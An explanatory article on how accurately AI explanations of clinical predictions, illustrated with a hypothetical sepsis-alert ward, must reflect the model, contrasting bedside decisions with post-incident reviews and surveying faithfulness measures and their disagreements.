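# How Accurate AI Explanations Must Be for Bedside Decisions and for Post-Incident Review

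## What explanation fidelity is and how the two uses differ

Explanation fidelity is how accurately an explanation of an AI system's output describes how the system produced it. Hospitals use AI systems to make estimates, such as how likely a patient is to deteriorate, and many of these systems display reasons next to the estimate. A separate program often works out those reasons, and they can be wrong even when the estimate is right. How much such an error matters depends on how the reasons are used. A clinician may have seconds to read them and decide whether to act, while an investigation team may read them weeks later to find out why a patient came to harm.

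Both situations arise with sepsis alerts. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an abnormal response to infection. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* reports about 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide in 2017. It also cites a finding that each hour of delay in treating septic shock, the most severe stage, was associated with a 7.6% increase in mortality. Alert software monitors the electronic patient record and warns staff early. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reviews a randomised trial in an emergency department, in which 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had such an alert, compared with 60.1% when they did not. The median time to antibiotics barely changed, at 46 minutes with the alert and 50 without.

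Suppose a surgical ward runs software of this kind (the ward, patients and numbers are illustrative). Every 15 minutes the software recalculates each patient's risk score from 0 to 100, and at 60 or above it sends the nurse an alert with a short panel of reasons. At 02:10 the nurse gets an alert for Patient A, who had bowel surgery two days ago and now scores 64. The panel lists high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), a fast heart rate and fast breathing. The nurse has about a minute to decide whether to call the doctor or repeat the observations later. In the next bay, Patient B's score stays at 43 all night, so the software sends no alert. By morning Patient B is in septic shock. Three weeks later a review team meets to ask why the software missed the case. The software also stored a panel for Patient B, which lists normal temperature and normal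 blood pressure as the reasons for the low score.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. The nurse faces a time-critical decision, one that a clinician must make before there is time to check the basis of the recommendation independently. The team is carrying out a post-incident review, an investigation after harm or a near miss to establish what happened, why, and what should change.

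### Models, outputs and kinds of explanation

The model is the part of the software that turns a patient's data into a score. Developers train it on the records of past patients. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts both the outcome of a system's task and any action it takes as its output. Patient A's score of 64 and the alert are therefore both outputs. Patient B's score of 43 is also an output, so reviewers can ask for an explanation of why no alert came.

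*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a single output, from global ones, which account for the model as a whole. The nurse's panel gives a local explanation, while a statement that breathing rate affects scores more than age does across all the ward's patients would be a global one.

The panel is also a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For Patient A, the score starts at 20, the ward average. Lactate adds 21 points, heart rate 12, breathing rate 9, and the other inputs together 2, for a total of 64.

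Some models need no separate explanation. A checklist that awards points for each abnormal sign is an inherently interpretable model, because anyone can read it and add up the points. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, so developers attach a post hoc explanation: a second method examines the opaque model after it has given its output. LIME, a popular method that McDermid and colleagues describe, makes altered copies of the one input in question, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in the formula become the explanation. Since the formula only approximates the model, it can be wrong about it. ("Post hoc" refers to the order of computation. Patient A's panel is post hoc even though it reached the nurse together with the alert.)

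Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, rate the explanations of interpretable models as more accurate than post hoc ones, but add that such a model can still be impossible to understand if it has more inputs than a person can grasp. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a neural network weights the parts of its input. Some researchers regarded those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

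### Fidelity, plausibility, correctness and completeness

Most researchers call fidelity "faithfulness", but their definitions differ. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The second definition is more useful to a hospital, because staff can observe how the score changes when an input changes but cannot look up a neural network's reasoning process. Explanation error is then the gap, on a given measure, between an explanation's description of the model and the model's behaviour. Anyone who quotes an explanation error has to name the measure, because several exist and two of them can rank the same pair of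 explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin and colleagues show.

Patient A's panel has a large explanation error that the nurse cannot detect from the screen. The error comes from a design choice also found in real systems. The model in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* uses both the patient's physiology and clinicians' actions, including whether anyone measured lactate. Staff may order that test because they already suspect sepsis, so the order itself is informative, and the developers found that inputs of this kind improved performance.

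Suppose the ward's model works the same way. An engineer reruns it on Patient A's record, changing only the lactate result, from high to normal. A reader of the panel would expect the score to fall 21 points to 43, but it falls only to 61, still high enough for an alert. When the engineer deletes the test from the record, the score does fall to 43. So 18 of the 21 points came from the fact that a colleague had ordered the test, and 3 came from the high lactate result. An intervention test is a check like this one, which changes one input or component and holds the rest fixed to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

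The nurse would probably still find the panel convincing, because high lactate is a textbook sign of sepsis. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful to the model. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give a hypothetical case in which a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The physician accepts the prediction without further scrutiny, but the model relied on the number of days since the last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about judges who see predictions of reoffending, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot assess fidelity by reading an explanation, since a reader who understood the model well enough to do so would not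 need the explanation.

An explanation can also sound strange but be mostly accurate. If the reason given for a sepsis alert is "A colleague ordered a lactate test", a nurse might dismiss it as a glitch. But it is close to the truth about the model, and it is useful because it means the alert partly repeats a suspicion that somebody on the ward already had.

As Phillips and colleagues stress, the fidelity of an explanation is also separate from whether the output is correct. If Patient B's score stayed low because there was no lactate test, a panel that showed this would be a faithful explanation of a wrong output, and very useful to the review team. A correct output can also come with false reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested AI models on clinical questions and checked which of the medical concepts they cited had actually driven their answers. The share was 19.2% for symptoms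 and 31.8% for anatomical concepts, the highest of any type. A clinician who checks only whether the answers are right would not find out which cited concepts had driven them.

Completeness is how much of the model's basis for an output the explanation mentions. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use the word as a synonym for "faithfulness". That blurs a distinction that matters at the bedside, because a short explanation can leave out a great deal and still be accurate. If Patient A's panel had listed only heart rate, with its 12 points, it would have been very incomplete but not necessarily false. Phillips and colleagues discuss the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which gives a reason in two words and omits why forecasters issued the warning. It would score lower on some measures for that omission, but they consider the brevity appropriate because a wide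 audience has to understand the message and act fast. Somebody debugging a system, by contrast, may want a long account of its internal steps and have time to study it.

### The nurse's minute and the team's three weeks

| | Bedside decision | Post-incident review |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads | The nurse or doctor looking after the patient | A team that may include clinicians, safety staff and engineers |
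| Question | Should I act on this output, for this patient, now? | Why did the software give this output, and what should change? |
| Time | Seconds or minutes | Days or weeks |
| What follows | Treatment, a test, a call for help, or waiting | A change to the model, the alert threshold, staff training or ward procedure |
| Chance of catching an error later | The patient's condition may expose a bad decision, but seldom the bad explanation behind it | The team can rerun the model before it reports; after that, the error may stay hidden until another patient comes to harm |
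| Patients affected | One per decision, but many if the panel misleads in the same way each time | Everyone the changed system will cover |

Bedside decisions, like post-incident review, need explanations that are true as well as convincing. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue that many explanations fit any given decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. Forensic and compliance work requires that one. When a service robot's user wonders why it took a longer route, they think it may be better to choose an explanation the user will accept. A nurse with a sepsis alert has more at stake than the robot's user, since a patient's treatment depends on the answer. Agarwal and colleagues hold that nobody should trade away fidelity in high-stakes fields such as healthcare.

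In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random but meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would put them off the wrong answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. So an explanation can help at the bedside with no fidelity at all, but a review team that used the same highlighting to look for a cause would be misled. Evidence that a panel improves nurses' decisions therefore doesn't show that a review can rely on it. A hospital also can't count on explanations looking worse when the model is wrong, since the ward's panel would probably look just as sensible on a false alarm.

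The two uses also differ in which errors do the most harm. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a patient who wants to know what to change to lower a cardiac risk with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The patient needs a short list with no false entries. The scientist is willing to read for longer and can weed out false entries, but does not want to miss a real one. The nurse is much like the patient. A review team starts out more like the scientist, because it can test each suspected cause but may never test one that is missing from the list. By the time it recommends a change, though, it also needs a list with no false entries. If it believes Patient B's panel, it may ask the developers to adjust how the model handles temperature and blood pressure, and the next patient without a lactate test will go unnoticed as well.

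McDermid and colleagues give the most complete account of who needs which explanation and when. They list eight groups of stakeholders: the people a prediction concerns, end users, expert users such as clinicians, regulators, service providers, accident and incident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. Explanations serve six purposes: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. An explanation can come before, with, or after the prediction.

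Expert users and investigators need different things from an explanation. At the moment of decision, the expert user wants confidence in a particular prediction, control over whether to accept it, and the means to challenge it. McDermid and colleagues suggest interpretable models and counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the inputs would have produced a different output. After an incident, the investigator wants clarity, compliance and improvement, using local and global explanations together. That combination makes sense for Patient B because a local explanation can help show what happened that night, and a global one can help show which other patients the model is likely to miss. In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward makes a related distinction between understanding what went wrong and preventing the next harm, and a review has to do both.

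The map is based on its authors' experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call it indicative and ask for empirical work to confirm it. It matches people with explanation methods but does not set how accurate those methods must be. For investigators, the suggested method is KernelSHAP, which only estimates each input's share of an output. That estimate may or may not be good enough to settle why Patient B got no alert. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg asked for a way to call an explanation method "sufficiently faithful" for practical use, as a matter of degree that might vary with the task or even the individual input. A hospital could write this judgement down as a fidelity target, a testable limit on explanation error for one stated use. The ward would need one target for bedside decisions and another for post-incident review. An 18-point error about lactate might make no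 difference to a nurse who can see that Patient A is breathing fast and would call the doctor anyway, but in the review the same error would hide the cause the team is looking for.

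## How explanation error is measured and why the measures disagree

The engineer who changed Patient A's lactate result found an 18-point gap between the panel and the model. That gap comes from one change to one input for one patient. To judge a whole explanation, or the method that produces it, an evaluator has to try other changes and combine the results into one number. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, each based on a different idea of what the explanation should get right.

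### The main measures

Some explanations are small models in their own right. A short decision rule that imitates an opaque model makes predictions, and, as Subhash and colleagues point out, these can be set against the original's. Write $f$ for the original model, $g$ for the stand-in and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the records of $n$ patients. The simplest measure is the share of patients for whom the two give the same answer:

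$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

The bracket is 1 when the answers match and 0 when they differ, so higher is better. For numerical scores, an evaluator can instead use the average squared difference, where lower is better.

Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP also use a stand-in, but for a single patient. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stand-in as a starting value plus one contribution for each input that is present. Patient A's panel has this form, and its total is right even though its number for lactate is wrong.

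Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the separate numbers with a measure they call infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^{2}\Big]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the patient, $I$ is a change to the inputs and $\phi$ is the list of attributions. The term $I^{\top}\phi$ is the fall in the score that the explanation predicts for that change, and the square brackets hold the actual fall. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the changes the evaluator chooses. Lower values are better. On a panel that gives contributions in points, the predicted fall is the sum of the points for the inputs that the change resets.

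Other explanations name reasons without numbers. For these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for models that read text, proposed a pair of measures. If $R$ is the set of inputs that the explanation names, $x_R$ is the record with only those inputs kept, and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the record with those inputs removed:

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R)\qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})$$

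Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when the model is given only the inputs named in the explanation. A small drop means those inputs are nearly enough to produce the score by themselves, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those inputs are removed. A large drop means the model can't reach the score without them, so higher is better. Comprehensiveness is the closest of these measures to completeness, because the score will stay high if the explanation has left out another input that can support it.

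To apply the two measures to an attribution, an evaluator must first choose how many of the top-ranked inputs count as named. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. They offer the measures as a starting point and say that how best to measure fidelity is an open question.

### An alert with two sufficient reasons

These measures can disagree even for a very small model. The one used here is illustrative, like the ward. Its score is 0.9 if lactate or breathing rate is high and 0.1 if neither is. For one patient both are high, so the score is 0.9. In this example, removing an input means resetting it to normal.

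Suppose the explanation is "lactate". If we keep only lactate, the score is still 0.9, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is perfect. If we remove lactate, the fast breathing keeps the score at 0.9, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is the worst result this model allows.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0 | 0 |
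| Breathing rate | 0 | 0 |
| Lactate and breathing rate | 0 | 0.8 |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0 |

Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates, give a third picture. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Start with both inputs normal and a score of 0.1, then switch them to the patient's values one at a time. If lactate goes first, it raises the score by 0.8 and breathing rate adds nothing. If breathing rate goes first, it gets the 0.8 and lactate gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each input receives 0.4. The general formula does the same for any set of inputs $F$:

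$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[s(S\cup\{i\})-s(S)\big]$$

$S$ is the group of inputs switched before input $i$, the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$, and the bracket is what switching $i$ then adds.

The two 0.4s correctly add up to 0.8, the amount by which this patient's score exceeds the minimum. But no single change to the record moves the score by 0.4. A nurse who read the panel as "a normal lactate would bring this down to 0.5" would be wrong, because the score would stay at 0.9.

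An explanation's infidelity here depends on whether the evaluator resets the inputs one at a time or together. If the evaluator resets one input at a time, the Shapley values predict a fall of 0.4 and the actual fall is 0, which gives an infidelity of 0.16. An explanation that assigned 0 to both inputs would have an infidelity of 0. If the evaluator resets both inputs together, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the explanation with two zeros has an infidelity of 0.64. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity under one distribution of changes, while the gradient, which records how the score responds to a tiny change in each input, has the lowest under another.

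Explanation methods can therefore disagree even when they all describe the model correctly. For this patient, removing inputs one at a time gives 0 and 0, adding them one at a time to a normal record gives 0.8 and 0.8, and Shapley values give 0.4 and 0.4. But some disagreements do reveal a fault. Fan and colleagues note that DeepLIFT, a fast method that works backwards through a network layer by layer, can give different attributions for two networks that always produce the same output. Methods that sample altered records, such as LIME, also have random error.

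One remedy is to report the joint effect of inputs. Interaction indices do this by comparing the joint effect of two inputs with their separate effects. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose among text options and found that these indices can detect redundant evidence. For the two-input alert, the joint effect is 0.8 and the separate effects add up to 1.6. The difference of −0.8 shows that each input can replace the other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving one number to the whole group.

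Whether "lactate" is a good explanation of this alert depends on what the nurse uses it for. It is a true and adequate reason for a nurse deciding whether to call the doctor. But a nurse who suspects that the laboratory mixed up the samples needs to know whether the alert would still have fired without the lactate result. It would have, because the breathing rate alone was enough to trigger it. The panel doesn't show this, so the nurse may dismiss the alert.

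Suppose the alert was false and a review team wants to know why it fired. A team that relied on sufficiency would accept "lactate" as a perfect explanation and might ask the developers to change how the model handles lactate. Even after that change, the next patient like this one would still set off the alert because of their breathing rate. If the team instead removed inputs one at a time, neither input would seem to matter, because the score stays at 0.9 after each removal. The team would have to remove both together to see what the alert depended on.

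High average agreement can hide the same problem. Suppose a model alerts when a patient has high lactate, fast breathing or both. In 1,000 records, 900 patients have neither sign, 60 have both, 30 have only high lactate and 10 have only fast breathing. The stand-in rule "alert if lactate is high" matches the model for 990 of them, or 99%. All ten mismatches are patients with fast breathing and normal lactate, so the rule would give the wrong answer in a review of any of those ten cases.

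| Measure | Better | Question at the bedside | Question in a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Higher | Does the simple rule on the screen give the model's answer for patients like this one? | Does the rule reproduce the failures as well as the routine cases? |
| Infidelity | Lower | If a repeat test changes this value, will the score move as the panel implies? | Do the panel's numbers predict what happens when engineers rerun the model on changed records? |
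| Sufficiency | Lower | Are the listed reasons enough for an alert? | Could these inputs alone have produced the output? |
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | Would the alert go away if the listed reasons turned out to be wrong? | Did the output depend on these inputs, or would others have produced it anyway? |

### The three choices behind a measure

Shanklin and colleagues offer the fullest account of why the measures differ. They rewrite eight published measures in one form:

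$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega;s)\,]$$

Evaluating an explanation $e$ of the score $s(x)$ requires three choices. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered versions of the patient's record to try. The rule $\ell$ assesses whether the model's response to each one counts in the explanation's favour. The operation $\mathcal{A}$, usually averaging, combines these assessments into one number.

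Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the named inputs are removed, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the named inputs are kept, and a smaller fall is better. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual falls over many changes to the inputs. Faithfulness correlation is calculated by removing random groups of inputs and correlating the actual falls with the sums of the attributions. Because correlation doesn't depend on the attributions' scale, it would stay the same if a software error doubled every attribution on a panel, while infidelity would change.

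Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because each accurately tests a different version of an incomplete claim. An explanation that consists only of the word "lactate" doesn't specify whether lactate was necessary or sufficient for the alert. If they are right, better instruments won't remove the disagreement, because the measures don't estimate the same quantity.

They also prove that the disagreement can be as bad as possible. Their example model has four inputs and a score of 20, and switching an input on never lowers the score. Resetting the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different numbers to these inputs. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the named reasons are the two inputs that each explanation ranks highest.

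| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure picks a different winner. The first explanation predicts every single-input change exactly and still comes last on the other two measures.

A constructed example shows that such reversals are possible but doesn't show how often they occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey with a reporting checklist, draws on earlier tests in which popular measures correlated only weakly and the method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. The survey recommends reporting several measures and where they disagree. This is better than reporting only the most favorable one, but a hospital with conflicting results still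 has to decide which to act on.

Shanklin and colleagues want that decision to be justified by the setting, and they test the idea on credit refusals. US law requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a form of Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in their scores among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

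The setting favours a reference close to the approval line. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an application it might have approved, and it is supposed to show people where they fell short. Official guidance lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. However, the bank's own illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile for every input.

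Knowing the setting helps less when factors act jointly. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to short history and heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet removing either short history or heavy use would lower the score by the full 4. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

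Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this case, but it would fail where either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. In the two-input sepsis alert, for example, correcting one factor changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues' method narrows the choice but doesn't complete it, because they leave open how to treat joint effects and leave the assessment and the averaging for future work.

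The choice of reference also matters on the ward. Patient A's panel starts from the ward average of 20, so it explains why the score is 64 rather than 20. The nurse wants to know why there is an alert, so she needs a comparison with a similar patient who scores just under the alert threshold of 60. For Patient B, who scored 43, the review needs a comparison with a similar patient who just reached 60.

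### What it means to remove an input

All of these measures except agreement depend on altered records, and a record can be altered in more than one way. The engineer's first check of Patient A's panel set lactate to normal, which gives an infidelity of (21 − 3)² = 324. The second check deleted the lactate test, which gives an infidelity of 0. By this measure, the panel's lactate entry is either badly wrong or perfect, depending on whether "without lactate" means a normal result or no test.

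The perfect score is the misleading one, because the panel names the high test result rather than the fact that the test was ordered. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns more generally that a change in the output after an input changes does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

Medical images have a similar problem. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, examine Integrated Gradients, a method that moves step by step from a reference image to the patient's image and adds up how the output responds to each pixel along the way. Common references are a black image, a blurred copy or random noise. None of these resembles the training data, so the model's responses to them may be unreliable. A blank reference can also look like the disease.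 In pressure recordings from the gullet, some disorders appear as missing pressure waves. A blank recording has no waves either, so the method finds no difference where the disease is.

Geiger and colleagues instead use a computer-generated healthy version of the same patient's image as the reference. It must give a near-neutral output, be clinically plausible and stay close to the original. On three medical image datasets, this produced attributions with higher fidelity than the usual references. The generated image only approximates the ideal reference, and in a synthetic test where the ideal was known, quality declined gradually as the reference moved away from it. For Patient A, the equivalent is a patient with the same record but a normal lactate result, which is ordinary on a surgical ward.

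*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this concern into its definition of a faithful explanation, which applies only relative to a stated model, family of changes and tolerance. The explanation must predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered records altered in that way. The ward's model would meet the training condition for a missing lactate test, since many patients in its training records never had one. It might not meet it for a missing heart rate, which staff measure in nearly everybody after surgery. If deleting heart rate then caused a large fall in the score, the fall could reflect how unusual the record is more than how important heart rate is.

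### Checks on explanation methods, and results on medical data

An explanation can look right because it reflects the input rather than the model. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for this in saliency maps, or heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly drove the output. The evaluator replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones and produces the heatmap again. If the new heatmap looks the same, the original can't have depended on what the model had learned. An explanation panel for a sepsis model would fail in the same way if it always listed lactate because textbooks do.

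In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration applied this kind of check to a model that detects breast lesions. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion, so they knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared two heatmap methods: Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the model to see what each contributes, and Eigen CAM, which extracts the main patterns in the model's internal activity. Ablation CAM had higher fidelity. They caution against using the model's accuracy alone as the test, because accuracy fell after randomisation with both methods, so both would have appeared faithful.

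Passing this check shows only that a heatmap depends on the model, and such a heatmap can still describe the model badly. Lago and colleagues therefore list stricter tests. In the white-box check, the evaluator applies the explanation method to a transparent model, such as a decision tree, and compares the explanation with the model's known rules. In deletion tests, the evaluator removes inputs in order of their supposed importance and checks that the most important ones have the largest effect. Even a map that does well on these tests has limits, and *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) warns against treating attribution maps as exhaustive explanations.

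Lago and colleagues test whether explanations are consistent for similar images, then whether they are plausible, and only then whether they are faithful. This order saves effort when a developer is choosing a display for clinicians, but it suits post-incident review less well. A review team that followed it could reject "a colleague ordered a lactate test" as implausible before finding out that it was true. Neither consistency nor the model's own confidence guarantees fidelity. One of the language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* gave highly consistent explanations with low fidelity, and Brom found a rank correlation of at most 0.38 between confidence and fidelity.

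Fan and colleagues ran the test closest to the sepsis alert. They trained three kinds of neural network on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They then compared six attribution methods with a baseline that highlighted inputs at random. They scored each method as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) for every pairing of network and task.

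| Method | Pairings in which it beat random highlighting |
|---|---|
| Chefer (attention-based) | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Chefer's method works only on networks with an attention mechanism, which is why it has six pairings. It beat Integrated Gradients in four of them. LIME came last overall, but in 2019 DeYoung and colleagues had found that it did particularly well on text, so a method's record on one kind of data is weak evidence of how it will do on another. A hospital needs results for its own model, or at least for a similar model on similar records.

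The combined score also favours post-incident review over bedside use. For the two-input alert, "lactate and breathing rate" scores 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8, while "lactate" alone and the irrelevant "temperature" both score 0. A review team needs the whole basis of the output, so it might accept that. A hospital choosing a bedside panel would want a measure that scores a short, true reason higher than an irrelevant one.

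### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, it is not safe to infer from a large positive attribution that raising the input would raise the score, or from an attribution of zero that the input makes no difference. Readers often make both inferences.

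The theorem covers methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score over a set of reference records. And if the model simply adds up separate effects, each input's attribution must depend on its own effect alone. (Bilodeau and colleagues call the first property "completeness", which is a different thing from mentioning all of the model's basis.) Suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near this patient, for instance that the score rises with lactate or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of recognising each account when it is the true one. The theorem states that

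$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and no test based on the attributions can beat that trade-off.

The proof constructs models that agree on the inputs the attribution method uses but respond differently to small changes in a patient's values. For example, two models could both score Patient A at 64 with a lactate of 4, and in both, lactate could contribute 21 points more for Patient A than it does on average for the reference patients. Both panels would then show 21 points for lactate, even if raising lactate from 4 to 5 increased the score in one model and lowered it in the other. The attributions are the same because they compare Patient A with distant reference patients and don't measure how the score changes near a lactate of 4.

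The result holds only if the model is flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are, and some reference records lie outside the range in question. For a purely linear model, the attributions do reveal the behaviour. The theorem also concerns the worst case over all the models a network could represent, and training might produce models whose attributions are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. None of the datasets held patient records, so we can only infer how far these results apply to a sepsis model.

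These findings are compatible with the hospital benchmark, in which SHAP beat random highlighting every time. Fan and colleagues asked whether removing the top-ranked inputs changes the score, which is close to what SHAP calculates, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked what happens when a value changes slightly. SHAP may well identify lactate as important to Patient A's score and still leave the nurse unable to tell whether a slightly higher result would raise the score.

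Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their example, an evaluator wants to know whether a 5% change in some inputs can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs do. With ten inputs that may act together, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. For one input, their formula gives a detection probability of $1-(1-0.4)^5\approx 0.92$ after five runs. A review team can therefore check a single suspected input, such as the lactate result, with a few runs, but the number needed grows very quickly when the cause may be a combination of inputs.

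## How much explanation error a decision can tolerate

A hospital can't judge whether a panel's explanation error is small enough from its size alone, because a large error may change nothing, while a small one can do harm if it tips a close decision the wrong way. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) therefore values an explanation by how much it improves the reader's decisions. It reanalyses two experiments in which people made judgements with an AI's help. In the first, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The explanations could add to what people were able to do alone, and all three kinds improved their decisions. In the second, which involved classifying the sentiment of a text, most of the explanations could add almost nothing, and they didn't help.

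### A decision model for the bedside

The small illustrative model below applies the same idea to the ward, using made-up numbers.

Suppose the software gives advice on every patient, either to call the doctor or to keep observing. Staff can see the advice alone or with a panel of reasons. The panel may help them reject wrong advice, but it may also lead them to reject right advice, and it takes time to read. It is worth showing if

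$$q\,\Delta d\,W-(1-q)\,\Delta r\,R-T>0$$

$q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong. $\Delta d$ is how much the panel changes the share of wrong advice that staff reject, and $\Delta r$ is how much it changes the share of right advice that they reject. $W$ is the harm from following wrong advice, $R$ is the harm from rejecting right advice, and $T$ is the harm from the time spent reading. The units of harm are arbitrary, so only the ratios between $W$, $R$ and $T$ matter.

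Suppose 10% of the advice is wrong, the average harm from following wrong advice is $W=20$, and the average harm from rejecting right advice is $R=10$. $W$ is larger because some wrong advice is to keep observing a patient who has sepsis. Rejecting right advice usually leads to an unnecessary call and some tests, and only occasionally to a missed case.

The nurse can't tell a faithful panel from an unfaithful one, but the two can lead to different decisions because they list different reasons. If a false alarm came mostly from someone having ordered a lactate test, a faithful panel would show this and give the nurse reason to doubt the alarm. An unfaithful panel that listed high lactate instead would make the alarm look better founded than it would with no panel. The model therefore assumes that faithful explanations raise the rate at which nurses reject wrong advice by 30 percentage points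 and that unfaithful ones lower it by 10.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rejection of wrong advice, $\Delta d$ | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Change in rejection of right advice, $\Delta r$ | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Gain on wrong advice, $q\,\Delta d\,W$ | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| Loss on right advice, $(1-q)\,\Delta r\,R$ | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Net value before reading time | +0.33 | −0.65 |

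An unfaithful explanation does about twice as much harm as a faithful one does good. If $p$ is the share of explanations that are faithful, the panel is worth showing when $0.33p-0.65(1-p)>T$, or

$$p>\frac{0.65+T}{0.98}$$

If the time spent reading is negligible, about 66% of the explanations must be faithful for the panel to be worth showing. If reading does harm of 0.2, a hundredth of the harm from following wrong advice, the requirement rises to 87%. Above 0.33, the ward does better to show the advice alone, even if every explanation is faithful.

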